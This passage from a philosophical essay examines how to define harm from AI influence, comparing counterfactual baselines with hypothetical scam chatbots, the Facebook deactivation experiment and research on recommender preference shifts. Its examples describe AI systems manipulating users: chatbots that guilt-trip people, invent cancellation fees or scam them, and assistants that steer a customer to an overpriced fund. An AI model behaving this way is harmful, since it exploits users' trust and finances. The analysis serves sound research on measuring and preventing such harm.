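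Sometimes the same agent would otherwise have done something worse. In a case that Beckers and colleagues call Tear Gas, the Joker sprays tear gas in one of Batman's eyes. If he had not done that, he would have sprayed both eyes, but he could also have left Batman alone. In an AI version, a user tries to cancel her subscription to a companion chatbot, and the chatbot makes her feel guilty enough to stay. If it had not used guilt, it would have threatened her with a cancellation fee that doesn't exist. Let her utility be 1 if the chatbot confirms the cancellation, 0.5 after the guilt trip and 0 after the threat. Compared with what the chatbot would otherwise have done, the guilt trip left her 0.5 better off. On that comparison, a company could make any manipulative tactic count as a benefit by giving its chatbot a worse one to fall back on.

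The formal definitions handle this case fairly easily. If the default action is to confirm the cancellation, the harm is 0.5. Beckers and colleagues get a similar result because their definition includes every available alternative, including the one in which the chatbot leaves her alone. However, choosing a better default for Acorn does not help with Dana's case, because silence is already the most natural default there.

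### Holding the other chatbot fixed

Richens and colleagues, in *Counterfactual harm*, deal with preemption by counting only some of an action's effects. In their example, Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. They point out that Alice's theft both took Bob's clubs and prevented an equally bad theft. When we say that Alice harmed Bob, we seem to be talking about her theft's effect on Bob, not on Eve.

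Path-specific harm makes this precise. We choose which causal routes to count, and then recalculate the outcome under the default action. A variable responds to the change along the routes we have chosen. Along any other route, it keeps the input it actually had. In the preemption case there are two routes from Acorn's pitch to Dana's savings, a direct one and one that goes through Birch. To count only the direct route:

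1. Leave out Acorn's effect on Birch. The equation B = 1 − A keeps its actual input, A = 1, so B stays at 0.
2. Set A to its default value of 0 in the equation for Dana's savings.
3. Calculate the result: S = (1 − 0)(1 − 0) = 1.

Dana would have kept her savings, so the direct harm is 1. The total harm, which counts every route, is still zero, and so is the harm along the route through Birch alone. Path-specific harms therefore need not add up to the total.

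The same method finds no harm under overdetermination. Birch's pitch does not depend on Acorn's in that case, so the direct route is the only route. Setting A to 0 gives S = (1 − 0)(1 − 1) = 0, and the harm is zero. No other choice of routes would help, because leaving out a route can only hold a variable at its actual value, and Birch actually made its pitch. The method works under preemption because the backup never had to act. If ten bots all message Dana at once and any one of them would have been enough, each has a direct harm of zero.

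It can also be hard to tell the two cases apart. Suppose that Birch does not check whether people still have savings, and its message arrives a minute after Dana has spent hers. In a similar example of Bradley's, Batman dies of a heart attack and a flaming cannonball hits his body a millisecond later. Acorn's message clearly came first. But B is now 1 whatever Acorn does, so the equations are those of overdetermination and the harm is zero.

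Beckers and colleagues solve the Batman case by adding variables for what he actually died of. For Dana, let P be 1 if she spends the money because of Acorn, and let Q be 1 if she spends it because of Birch. Then P = A, Q = B(1 − P) and S = (1 − P)(1 − Q). If we hold Q at its actual value of 0 and remove Acorn's message, Dana keeps her savings, and the harm is 1 again. So the verdict depends on whether the model includes which message she acted on. This may be easy to find out with bank transfers, but a person who changes her mind after a month of reading persuasive messages from several sources may not know herself which of them persuaded her.

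Actual causation, which Beckers and colleagues use in place of but-for dependence, gives the same answer as path-specific harm in the preemption case. We may hold Birch's silence fixed, and then Acorn's pitch caused the loss. If the default utility is that of keeping her savings, Acorn harmed Dana. (One of their own examples is a military drone that mistakenly bombs a refugee camp which rebels were about to destroy.)

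The test gives a different result for overdetermination. Changing Acorn's pitch alone makes no difference, whatever we hold fixed, because Birch's actual value is 1. The same goes for changing Birch's alone. But changing both to 0 saves Dana's money, and neither pitch is superfluous, since neither passes the test alone. The cause of her loss is therefore the two pitches together, so the pair harmed Dana and neither bot did so alone. In Halpern's theory, each pitch is "part of a cause".

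Richens and colleagues could also get this result by treating the two pitches as a single action, with silence from both bots as the default. This would be reasonable if one company ran both bots. It is less natural for two scammers who have never heard of each other, because no agent performed the combined action.

Beckers and colleagues also complain that Richens and colleagues don't explain how to choose the causal routes, which gives whoever builds the model an extra way to get the answer they want. The reply is that researchers who study path-specific effects in medicine already have to choose the routes, and that the default utility is a choice of the same kind. But the complaint has some force when the parties to a dispute choose the routes, since Acorn's owner would prefer the total harm.

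### One causal structure, two verdicts

The choice of routes can matter even when two cases have exactly the same equations. Richens and colleagues discuss the following pair:

- **The lesser robbery.** Bob has $2. Alice, a thief, notices that Eve, a better thief, is about to take all of it. Alice moves first and steals $1, which makes it impossible for Eve to rob him.
- **The merciful shooting.** Eve has captured Bob and is going to torture him to death. Alice is too far away to stop her, but she can shoot Bob, and he dies painlessly.

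Intuitively, Alice harms Bob when she robs him but not when she shoots him, yet the same model fits both stories. Let E be 1 if Eve is present, A be 1 if Alice acts, and F be 1 if Eve carries out her plan, and let Y measure how well things go for Bob. In slightly simplified form, the equations are A = E, F = E(1 − A) and Y = A + 2(1 − A)(1 − F). Y is 2 if neither Alice nor Eve acts, 1 if Alice acts, and 0 if Eve does.

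Alice acts, so Y is 1. If she hadn't, Eve would have carried out her plan and Y would have been 0, so the total harm is zero. But if we hold Eve's inaction fixed, Y would have been 2 without Alice's action, so the direct harm is 1. Richens and colleagues use the direct harm for the robbery and the total harm for the shooting. They justify the difference by pointing out that Alice fired to change what Eve would do. On their view, "Did Alice harm Bob?" has no single answer, because they also accept that the shooting has a direct harm of 1, which answers the separate question of whether shooting someone is harmful in itself.

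We can construct the same pair of cases with AI influence. In one, a chatbot cons Dana out of $100, and her bank responds by freezing her account, which happens to block a $200 scam. In the other, a fraud-protection assistant detects the $200 scam in advance and persuades her to lock her money away, which costs her $100 in penalties. In both cases Dana loses $100 instead of the $200 she would otherwise have lost, but most of us would say that only the con harmed her.

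The comparative account was attractive partly because we could apply it to a boulder or a chatbot without deciding whether either intended anything. If the choice between direct and total harm depends on why the agent acted, we lose that advantage in these cases. We could instead adopt a fixed rule, such as always leaving out routes that run through other agents' decisions, but that rule would imply that the fraud-protection assistant harmed Dana.

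The definition from Beckers and colleagues initially treats the two cases alike. If the default is that Bob survives in one case and keeps both dollars in the other, both of Alice's acts are harmful but not strictly harmful, because Bob would have fared worse without them. Distinguishing the cases would require lowering the default utility in the shooting case, perhaps on the grounds that Bob could no longer expect to live.

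Richens and colleagues think this definition also finds harm where there is none. Their main example is a soldier drowning in a river. His officer could swim out to rescue him, and is responsible for doing so if he can. Two enemy snipers are watching. One will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and the other will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank, and the soldier is shot.

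The officer could not have saved the soldier. But suppose we hold fixed that the sniper waiting for a rescue attempt did not fire. If the officer had swum out, the other sniper would not have fired either, and the soldier would have lived. So the officer's decision not to swim out was an actual cause of the death. As in the earlier case where Alice keeps her golf clubs and Eve robs Bob, any default utility high enough to count the sniper's shot as harm makes the officer's decision harmful too. The harm is also strict, because a real rescue attempt would have left the soldier no worse off than he was.

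A similar case for an AI system would be a bank's assistant that fails to warn Dana about Birch, when a warning would only have triggered a different scam aimed at people who have just been warned. The assistant may deserve blame for not trying, but it seems wrong to say that it harmed her. Total harm, as Richens and colleagues define it, is zero here, as it is for the officer. They could get a positive number for the officer by holding only one sniper fixed, but they see no reason to do that calculation. They compare the rival definition, in this example, to computing the harm for every possible choice of routes and then taking the largest.

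Beckers and colleagues give a related example based on *Sophie's Choice*. A woman must decide which of two children will live, and either decision would be equally bad for her. If we hold fixed that the child she chose survives, then choosing the other would have left both alive. Her decision therefore strictly harms her on their definition, although there is no harm on the but-for comparison. Her situation is terrible, but the decision itself doesn't seem to have harmed her, since no other decision would have been better. Together, these cases suggest that holding facts fixed is too useful to give up, but that we need to restrict which facts we hold fixed.

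### Harm by several persuaders together

*Over-Determined Harms and Harmless Pluralities* (Petersson, 2018) describes a popular strategy that keeps the simple comparison but applies it to a group of events instead of a single act. Derek Parfit suggested this strategy, and Neil Feit later defended it. On this view, several events can harm someone together even if none of them does so alone. The group that does the harm is the smallest one such that the person would have been better off if none of its events had occurred.

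Under overdetermination, this group is the pair of pitches, as it was for actual causation. If ten bots each make a sufficient pitch, all ten harmed Dana together. Under preemption, Birch never made a pitch, but removing Acorn's pitch alone would not have helped. The smallest group therefore seems to be Acorn's pitch and whatever put Birch in position, such as its owner's decision to switch it on. This would mean that Acorn harmed Dana only as part of a group that includes a bot she never heard from, which most people would not say about a successful scam.

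Another difficulty is that several groups can tie for the smallest. Suppose three bots message Dana and she would give in to any two of them. Silencing one bot would not save her, but silencing any two would, so three pairs are tied, and it is not obvious whether all of them harmed her or none did. The phrase "if they had not occurred" is also ambiguous for a group. It could mean that neither pitch occurred or only that they did not both occur. In the second sense, the nearest alternative might be one where Acorn is silent and Birch persuades her, in which case the pair made no difference to Dana either.

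In *Plural harm*, Carlson, Johansson and Risberg (2023) argue that Feit's version and a more recent one by Magnus Jedenheim Edling are "fatally flawed", and they doubt that any appeal to plural harm can solve the problem. Even if a version survived their criticism, it would leave open how much of the harm to assign to each persuader. That is a serious gap for anyone deciding which of ten companies should compensate Dana. But a regulator who only wants to know whether the ten bots are harmful as a group could still use the group comparison.

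### Compared with doing nothing

Another approach judges each act on its own but always compares it with doing nothing. Immerman's *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem* holds that an agent harms someone exactly when that person would have been better off had the agent done nothing. Immerman uses an example from Norcross in which Bobby Knight, in a rage, chokes a philosopher. Without anger-management training, Knight would have dismembered his victim. On the plain account, the choking did not harm the philosopher and even benefited him. Immerman imagines the philosopher replying that he would have been much better off if Knight had left him alone.

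The two accounts can also disagree in the opposite direction. Suppose you cheer up a sad friend with kind words, but you would otherwise have taken her out for a meal, which she would have enjoyed even more. Your words harmed her on the plain account but not on Immerman's, because she is better off than if you had done nothing.

The manipulative companion chatbot is like Knight. Compared with doing nothing, its guilt trip made the user worse off, and the threat it held in reserve is irrelevant. One could also say, as Norcross might, that the guilt trip was harmful compared with confirming the cancellation and beneficial compared with the threat. Immerman objects that this view counts too many acts as harms or benefits. Giving a poor person $100 would be harmful compared with giving her $200, and a gruesome murder would benefit the victim compared with a more gruesome one. He also thinks that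 conversational context cannot explain our reaction to Knight, because the choking still seems harmful even though everyone discussing the case knows about the dismemberment.

Hanna instead compares what happened with the nearest world in which the agent does not freely perform an act with the same fundamental intention. Knight intended to hurt the philosopher, and without that intention he would presumably have left him alone. Immerman criticises this account too. Suppose Knight has the delusion that hitting people with a baseball bat improves their character. If he had not been trying to hurt the philosopher, he would have tried to help him with the bat, so the choking would again count as harmless on Hanna's account. Immerman's own account does not depend on intentions, which are hard to measure in software, and he suggests extending it to non-agents such as earthquakes.

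Dana's case is a harder one for the account. If Acorn had done nothing, Birch would have persuaded her, so the account implies that Acorn did not harm her. Immerman accepts this kind of result. He imagines two mafia organisations that each order a member to kill the same politician. If one gunman kills him, knowing that the other would have done so, the account implies that the killing was not harmful. Immerman defends this by comparing the gunman to someone who pushes a pedestrian out of the path of one car and accidentally into the path of another. The pedestrian would have died anyway, and we don't think that the rescuer harmed her. Immerman finds it hard to see why only the gunman's case should involve harm. I think the comparison shows that some of our reaction to the gunman is about blame. But a definition that counts a successful scam as harmless only because a rival was waiting will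 still strike most people as wrong.

Immerman adds a test for sets of actions by several agents. In his example, one killer sedates a witness with a slow poison and a partner then stabs the witness to death. Each action, given the other, spares the witness some pain. But if neither killer had done anything, the witness would have lived, so the set of actions is harmful. By the same test, Acorn and Birch together harmed Dana when they both messaged her. It's less clear that the test helps when Birch stayed silent, because the set then contains only Acorn's action. Immerman leaves open whether each action in a harmful set is itself harmful, and how to divide the harm between the actions.

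A more general objection concerns neglect. Someone who adopts a dog and then ignores it seems to harm it, but he has done nothing. Immerman answers that this is a failure to benefit, and that such failures can be worse than many harms. The same would apply to a medication assistant that stops sending reminders to a patient who relies on them. This answer is consistent, but anyone using the account to assess AI systems would have to look for serious failures to benefit as well as for harm.

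### Evaluating a different act

In *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit*, Thieme argues that the comparison is fine but we apply it to the wrong thing. When Jill punches Jack and would otherwise have shot him dead, we can describe what she did as punching him or as attacking him. If she had not attacked him at all, she would have left him alone. The plain account therefore implies that the punch benefited him and the attack harmed him.

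Thieme calls the underlying assumption, that we can evaluate any act by comparing it with not doing that act, "omnism". He rejects it and holds that only some sets of alternatives are relevant in a given situation. In Jack's case, the relevant alternatives are being attacked and not being attacked. Fred Feldman had earlier distinguished the punch from the attack in much the same way, but he evaluated each by comparing it with not doing it. Immerman objects that on Feldman's approach the punch, which is the more specific act, counts as harmless even though it disfigured Jack.

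Another argument against the plain account comes from practical reasoning. Arya has a painful disease and must take one of three drugs. The red one would cure her, one blue one would leave her with a life not worth living, and the other blue one would be even worse. She doesn't know the effects, and she takes the less bad blue drug because she likes the colour. Otherwise she would have taken the worse blue one, so on the plain account the drug she took benefited her. But if an act benefits you overall, your own good should give you sufficient reason to do it, and Arya had no such reason to choose a life not worth living when a cure was available. Comparing the blue drug with the red one gives the right answer, that the drug she took did not benefit her.

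For the companion chatbot, the relevant comparison is presumably between manipulating the user and not manipulating her. That comparison also covers a chatbot that uses guilt and the false threat together when either alone would have kept her subscribed. In Thieme's parallel case, Al Capone shoots a man and blows him up at the same moment. The man would have died even if Capone had not shot him, so we find a difference only if we compare killing him with not killing him.

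The difficulty is choosing the set. Thieme ties relevance to the prudential questions a situation raises, which are questions about what would be good for the person. The user might say the question was whether the chatbot would manipulate her, while the company might say it was how the chatbot should try to keep her. If the company is right, guilt compares well with the threat. Unless the account gives a principled reason to prefer her question, the company can get the verdict it wants by describing the choice differently.

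Dana's case raises a separate problem, because Thieme's alternatives are acts available to one agent. Capone could have refrained from both the shooting and the explosion, but Acorn cannot refrain on Birch's behalf. If Acorn can only make its pitch or stay silent, Dana loses her savings either way. To find harm here, one would have to evaluate what the two bots did together. Thieme says a complete theory should cover collective acts, but it seems strange to treat what the bots did as a collective act when they have never communicated.

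### Giving up the counterfactual test, or keeping it

In a more recent paper, *The New Challenge of Preemption and Overdetermination*, Thieme (2026) argues that no version of the counterfactual account, including repaired ones, deals adequately with these cases, and defends an account in which grounding has a role. Grounding is the relation between a fact and whatever makes it the case, as when a team has won because it scored more goals. It is neither causation nor a matter of what would have happened otherwise.

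If grounding matters to harm, we would have to ask what Dana's bad outcome consists in, as well as whether she would have avoided it. In the preemption case, it consists in a particular purchase, which she made because of Acorn, and Birch had nothing to do with it. That seems a promising way to explain why a backup scammer is irrelevant. It is less obvious how grounding would divide responsibility when one purchase follows two simultaneous messages. Dividing responsibility may be harder still when the harm is a gradual change of opinion to which many feeds and chatbots have contributed.

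Others would keep the simple test. Northcott (2021), in *Pre-emption cases may support, not undermine, the counterfactual theory of causation*, concedes that intuition goes firmly against a simple counterfactual theory of causation in some preemption cases, but only in some. He argues that scientific practice gives us good reason to want such a theory, and that we can support one if we always specify the contrast. His argument concerns causation, not harm directly, but the same defence could be made of a but-for test of AI influence.

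How attractive that is depends on what the judgment is for. The but-for answer is the useful one for an app store that is deciding whether to remove Acorn and can do nothing about Birch, because removing Acorn would not save Dana's money. But if a court is deciding whether Acorn's owner must pay her back, a second scammer seems a very poor excuse.

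## Worse off than with no AI influence at all?

In the cases of Dana and the two scam bots, the obvious alternative to a pitch was saying nothing. The no-action baseline likewise compares AI influence in general with no AI influence at all.

This baseline matches how people usually talk about harm. Someone who says a feed made her miserable normally means she would have been happier without it, not that a better feed was possible. The baseline also resembles the untreated control group that medical researchers use to find out what a drug does. It is also fairly hard for a company to rig, since the comparison stays the same even if the company could have used a worse tactic.

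However, some bad advice passes the test. If the savings assistant had said nothing, the bank's customer would presumably have left her money in the ordinary account. If the expensive fund grows faster than the account even after its yearly charge, the assistant made her better off. The cheaper fund would have been better still, but on this baseline, failing to recommend it counts as a smaller benefit rather than a harm.

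*The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* objects more generally that in most standard cases, it is neither true that the victim would have been better off without the harmful event nor true that he would not have been. For example, a man who had spent less time with a chatbot last year might have seen more of his friends or might have watched more television, and perhaps nothing settles which. The causal models give a probability in such cases, like the 5/7 chance in the sleep-aid example. But in that example the user's type did settle the answer, and the probability only reflected our ignorance of her type. If nothing settles the answer, we can still say that the chatbot lowered the man's chances of a good year, but that is a weaker claim than saying it left him worse off.

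### Worse off than before

The no-action baseline is easy to confuse with the person's state before she used the AI, since both describe her without it. Suppose a widower's mood falls from 6 out of 10 to 5 during the months when he talks to a companion chatbot, but would have fallen to 3 without it. Someone who compared only his mood before and after would conclude that the chatbot had harmed him, when it left him better off than he would have been. Now suppose a pupil's reading score rises from 5 to 6 with an AI tutor, when ordinary lessons would have raised it to 7. The same comparison would make the tutor look helpful, even though she would have done better without it.

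Some technical proposals treat any large change in people as suspect. Carroll and colleagues criticised these proposals in 2023 because people change anyway. Training a system to minimise such changes would also reward it for keeping its users' opinions fixed.

Philosophers have defended a more careful comparison with the past. Rabenberg notes that Judith Jarvis Thomson held such a view in 1990 but had rejected it by 2011. More recently, Zhou argues in *What it means to suffer harm* that to suffer harm just is to become worse off than one was before. In *What it means for an event to harm*, Zhou (2024) adds a causal condition, that an event harms a person if and only if it causes her to be worse off than before, at least in some respect.

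Under the causal condition, the drug in the earlier case doesn't count as harming the dying patient, because it slows the decline and doesn't cause it. The same goes for the widower's chatbot. The account also fits Dana's case, because Zhou relies on common-sense judgements about causes rather than a but-for test. By that standard, Acorn's pitch caused her loss, whatever Birch was about to do.

The pupil is a harder case. Her reading has improved, so on this account the tutor did not harm it, however much better she would have done in ordinary lessons. A chatbot that talks a man out of treating his long-standing depression may leave him exactly as he was, in which case it didn't harm him either. Zhou defends this view against the objection that harm doesn't require worsening. But the account leaves an awkward gap in a test for AI influence, because a system can do a lot of damage by preventing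 people from getting better.

### Natural preference shifts

If people change anyway, using the no-action baseline means estimating how they would have changed. Two papers from 2022 tried to do this, mainly for recommender systems. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) first ask how a user's preferences would develop in an ideal case, where she could see and process all the available content and choose freely among it. Nobody can collect data on such a user, so they substitute a recommender that shows items at random. They define the user's natural preference shifts as the changes in preferences that would occur with this random recommender.

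They estimate these shifts in three steps:

1. Collect records of what earlier recommenders showed each user and what she chose.
2. Train a neural network to estimate each user's next preferences from her history. Nobody observes preferences directly, so the method assumes a formula for how preferences lead to choices. Training adjusts the network until its estimates predict the choices that people really made.
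3. Simulate the future. Draw some items from the recommender being studied, simulate the user's choice, add the choice to her history, and estimate her preferences again.

Repeating the third step forecasts how her preferences would develop under a recommender that nobody has deployed. Doing this with random items gives the natural shifts in her preferences.

The next task is to measure how far a recommender moves people away from this natural course. The paper represents both preferences and items as lists of numbers, and the value of an item x to a user with preferences u is their product, u·x. The departure is

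D = Σ E[x_t·u_t − x_t·ũ_t]

where the sum runs over time steps, x_t is the item she chooses at step t, u_t is her preferences under the recommender, and ũ_t is what her preferences would naturally have been. D is large when the recommender has led her to value things that she would not otherwise have valued.

To penalise such departures, the training objective scores the chosen items by the user's current preferences, her initial preferences and her natural preferences, then adds the three scores together. A recommender therefore cannot get a high total just by making its users easier to please.

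Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, because checking the estimates required knowing the users' true preferences. Each user's preferences were a position on a circle. The users started close together, and they behaved more predictably in some parts of the circle than in others, which gave a recommender a reason to move them. Without the penalty, a recommender trained to maximise long-term engagement drove users away from their starting point and concentrated them in one region. The scores were as follows:

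| Value of chosen items, according to | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural preferences | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Total | 6.33 | 16.05 |

These recommenders trained on the simulated users themselves. When Carroll and colleagues instead trained them on the neural network's imitation of those users, the total was still 15.52 with the penalty but only 3.36 without it.

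The higher total is unsurprising because the penalised recommender was trained to maximise it. Engagement, in the first row, matters more to a company, and it fell by about 30%, which the paper describes as slight. Carroll and colleagues also acknowledge that they designed the simulation to give the recommender something to gain from shifting preferences, and that real people's preferences are more complicated. The results show that the method can work when its assumptions hold, but they are not evidence about what actual feeds do to people.

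D also doesn't measure harm. A recommender that introduced someone to a lifelong love of chess would score badly on it. Carroll and colleagues intend large departures to prompt further investigation, and they accept that the penalty will discourage some safe recommenders.

### The delicate state

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, focus on the system's incentives instead. They call part of the world delicate if it is subtle, meaning hard to specify a reward for, and manipulable, meaning that deliberate attempts to change it can easily do damage. A person's political beliefs might be an example. Designers may not know how to rank political beliefs, and it may be unethical to build such a ranking into a system. They propose removing any incentive for the system to change these beliefs.

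The method uses the same idea as path-specific harm. To evaluate an action during training, it replaces the delicate state that would follow with one drawn from that state's natural distribution, meaning the distribution it would have under a default action. Everything else responds to the action as usual. If a is the action, ā is the default and Z is the delicate state, an ordinary system maximises U(a, Z_a), while a system trained this way maximises U(a, Z_ā). An action whose only benefit comes from changing Z therefore scores no higher than the default.

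Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to set the natural distribution. The most principled is to simulate what would happen under a trusted default policy. If that is too difficult, designers can use a rule for how the state normally evolves, or hold the state at its current value. Holding it fixed brings back the comparison with an earlier state, which is reasonable only if the state would have changed little.

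In one of the paper's examples, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point. The short route would earn 10, but a person is standing in the way, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short route. If the calculation holds the person's position fixed, pushing gains nothing, so the agent takes the long route. However, if the person falls into the river by accident, the agent will take the short route, and its objective gives it no reason to pull the person out.

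The paper also includes a simulated recommender whose users become more interested in whatever topics they see. All three versions of the method slowed the drift in users' preferences without much loss of accuracy. But preferences drifted even when the recommendations were random, and an accurate recommender made them drift faster because it kept showing people the same topics. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing the incentive is enough for safety only if the delicate state is stable, meaning unintended side effects are unlikely to damage it. They think stability will be hard to prove. So a system could have no incentive to change its users and still leave them worse off than they would have been without it.

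*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) puts the two 2022 proposals in a common framework. It defines a system as influencing someone's preferences if the system changes the probabilities of how those preferences will develop, compared with an inaction policy under which it always does nothing. The paper compares eight possible training objectives and treats both proposals as similar to the one that scores outcomes by the preferences the person would have had under inaction.

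An example adapted from Derek Parfit shows why this objective may not prevent bad influence. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. Left alone, he would keep the ambition but never act on it. A system that scores outcomes by these natural preferences will encourage him to write poetry, but he comes to dislike living as a poet. The outcome still scores well by his natural preferences, even though he is miserable.

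Stricter objectives have a different problem. One requires the person's preferences to develop exactly as they would have under inaction, and in most of the paper's examples this leaves doing nothing as the only acceptable policy. Another allows influence if every set of preferences that the person could come to have rates the policy at least as highly as inaction. That would permit some teaching and therapy, but it too often rules out everything except inaction. (Which preferences should judge the result is a separate problem.)

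### Paying people to leave Facebook and Instagram

Researchers can also approximate the no-action baseline by removing a system from the lives of randomly chosen people. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment of this kind on social media and emotional state. Academics and Meta, which owns both platforms, ran it together before the 2020 US presidential election, and the academics had the final say over the analysis and the text.

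The study included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, who all spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. The researchers offered $150 to a random 27% if they deactivated their accounts for six weeks. They offered the others $25 to deactivate for only the first week, so that everyone would go through the same process. Before and after, participants reported how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. Since 15–20% of the six-week group still used the platform on a typical day, the researchers adjusted their estimates to give the effect on people who stayed away because of the payment.

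Deactivating Facebook improved an index of the three answers by 0.060 standard deviations, enough to move the median user from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The estimate for Instagram was 0.041 standard deviations, but was not statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for the many other outcomes they tested. In an exploratory analysis, the Instagram effect was largest for women aged 18 to 24, at 0.111 standard deviations.

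The effects are small, and less than 1% of the people invited took part. The effects are also those of whole platforms, not just the algorithms that choose the posts. Still, the study supports using a real control group. When Allcott and colleagues used standard non-experimental methods to estimate the same effects from their data, the errors were unpredictable in direction and the estimates sometimes had the wrong sign.

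### What would happen without the system?

According to data from participants' phones, people who deactivated Facebook used it for 37 fewer minutes a day, but their total time on apps fell by only 9 minutes. People who deactivated Instagram used it for 20 fewer minutes a day, with no clear change in their total time on apps. The experiment therefore compared using Instagram mostly with using other apps, rather than with spending time offline.

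This can hide harm in the same way as a waiting scammer. Suppose three apps each lower a user's mood by the same amount, and whenever she gives one up she spends the time on the other two. An experiment that removed only one app would find no effect, even if she would be much happier without any of them. Similarly, leaving Facebook could have a small effect even if leaving social media altogether would have a much larger one.

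Random content avoids the problem of substitution, but it is not really an absence of influence. Very few people would look at random posts if recommender systems did not exist, and in the simulation from Farquhar and colleagues, even random recommendations changed what users liked. A feed with the newest posts first is another candidate, but that is a different way of running the platform. Chatbots also have no obvious equivalent of a random recommender, because we would learn little about harm by comparing a conversation with random sentences.

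Which of these alternatives to use as the baseline depends on the decision the comparison is for. A user thinking of deleting one chatbot should ask what she would do instead, which may well be to use a rival chatbot. A government thinking of banning such chatbots for children should compare them with a world where children don't have the rival chatbots either.

Another difficulty is that the natural course may be bad. Suppose a man's friends are drawing him into a hostile political movement. Without any AI, his hostility would rise from 3 to 8 on a ten-point scale over the next year. With a recommender that shows him other views, it rises only to 4. If hostility is bad for him, then on the comparative account the recommender benefits him. But D would be large, because he values articles that his more hostile self would have hated. Training that penalises D would push the recommender towards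 articles that his more hostile self would have liked.

The two methods use the baseline differently. In the definition of harm it is a floor, and a system does no harm by leaving people above it. In the penalty it is closer to a target, and the system can be penalized for departing from it in either direction. The target makes sense only if the natural course is reasonably safe, as Carroll and colleagues assume. The floor has the same weakness as in Dana's case, since a recommender that itself led the man to 8 would count as harmless.

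How well off someone would be without the system may also depend on whether other people still use AI. Suppose everyone in a school year has a companion app, and they have mostly stopped meeting in person. Their average well-being is 5 out of 10. If nobody had the app, it would be 7, but a pupil who gave it up alone would have nobody to meet and would fall to 4. The app therefore benefits the average pupil by one point compared with giving it up alone, but harms them by two points compared with nobody having it.

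The deactivation experiment could not detect an effect like this, because participants left while nearly all their friends stayed. Allcott and colleagues say the results could differ if many users left at once. They compare their estimate with an earlier study of Facebook's arrival at American colleges in 2004 and 2005, when whole student bodies gained access at about the same time. That study found Facebook worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about 40% more than theirs did. We would expect this if the collective effect is worse than the individual one. But the earlier study covered only students, and Facebook had no news feed at the time, so the difference could have other causes.

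Past use raises a similar problem for a single person. A forecast of her natural preference shifts has to start from her current preferences, which years of recommendations may already have changed. Switching her to random content today would not show what she would have been like if she had never used a recommender. The no-action baseline is much clearer for a single message, such as the sleep aid recommendation, because the assistant could have stayed silent and little else would have been different.

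## Worse off than under the system's ordinary behaviour?

A bank that offers a savings assistant expects it to answer when a customer asks what to do with her savings. If she complains, it will probably be that the assistant should have answered differently. The default-policy baseline makes this kind of comparison, between the answer she got and another answer the assistant could have given.

We often judge doctors this way. *Counterfactual harm* describes a doctor whose clinical guidelines require treatment 1 from the earlier medical example. He gives a patient nothing, and she dies. He did her no harm compared with no treatment, but the harm is 0.6 compared with following the guidelines, because her death shows she would not have recovered untreated and the treatment had a 60% chance of curing her. A passing stranger with no duty of care who also left her untreated would score zero, as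 Alice did when she kept her golf clubs.

An AI assistant's behaviour could be compared with several standards. One is neutral presentation, such as listing every fund with its charges, though somebody still has to decide which fund comes first. Another is a human adviser in the same job, who might be biased by commission. A third is the previous version of the model, which may have been just as bad. Since a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, the standard may have to be a range of possible replies. Richens and colleagues' definition of harm allows for a default that involves chance.

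### Three meanings of "default"

"Default" can mean what this system usually does, what systems of its kind usually do, or what the system ought to do. Suppose the customer invests $10,000 for a year and every fund grows by 6% before charges. The favoured fund charges 1.5%, so she ends up with $10,450. Assistants at other banks push their own funds, which typically charge 2%. The cheaper fund charges 0.2%, and she would have picked it from a full list.

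| Meaning of "default" | What the assistant would have done | Her savings after a year | Verdict on the actual advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What this system usually does | Recommend the favoured fund | $10,450 | No harm |
| What its kind usually does | Recommend a fund that charges 2% | $10,400 | $50 benefit |
| What it ought to do | List every fund with its charges | $10,580 | $130 harm |

The bank and the customer could agree on every number in the table and still disagree about whether the assistant harmed her.

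Beckers and colleagues describe a similar dispute about a hospital that uses an AI system to look for tumours in brain scans. The system is more accurate overall than human doctors, but it misses one patient's operable tumour, and he dies. Both sides accept that he would probably have lived if a human had read the scan. His family therefore says the system harmed him. The hospital replies that using the system is the best policy, so the only fair comparison is with what could have happened under that policy.

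Going back to human doctors would mean more missed tumours, which gives the hospital a reason to keep the system. But the system still left this patient worse off than a human doctor would have.

Using a system's own habits as the default does help detect faults. If an assistant nearly always lists every fund but one day leaves out the cheapest, comparing that reply with its usual behaviour will show that the reply is harmful. The comparison works only because the usual behaviour was good.

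### When manipulation is the default

If the default is the system's usual behaviour, a system that always manipulates people harms nobody by doing so, because an action cannot be harmful compared with itself. The companion chatbot that makes users feel guilty about cancelling would count as harmless as long as it did this to everyone.

Comparing each version with the one before it helps only a little. Suppose a company scores its users' well-being after every update and ignores any drop of up to three points, which could be noise. Each update makes the chatbot slightly more manipulative and lowers the score by two points. After ten updates, users are 20 points worse off than with the original, yet every update has passed. The company could avoid this by comparing every version with the original, but this works only if the original was good.

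Comparing a system with its competitors fails in a different way. Suppose there are ten companion apps, and a user who tries to cancel ends up with a well-being of 10 if the app lets her cancel and 6 if it uses guilt. When only one app uses guilt, the typical app lets people cancel, so the guilt trip counts as a harm of 4. Once all the others have copied it, the same guilt trip counts as harmless, although many more users are now worse off. An app that then went back to letting people cancel would count as benefiting them by 4.

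It is sometimes reasonable for a default to follow custom, as in the tipping example. If Americans stopped tipping and restaurants raised wages to compensate, we could reasonably say that not tipping no longer harmed anyone. But users get no such compensation when guilt trips become normal.

Switching from default actions to default utilities does not solve this by itself. If the default utility depends on what a user can expect, it matters whether "expect" means what she can predict or what she has a right to. A user who has only known manipulative apps can predict that the next one will manipulate her, but she may still have a right to better treatment.

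### Should the default be a norm?

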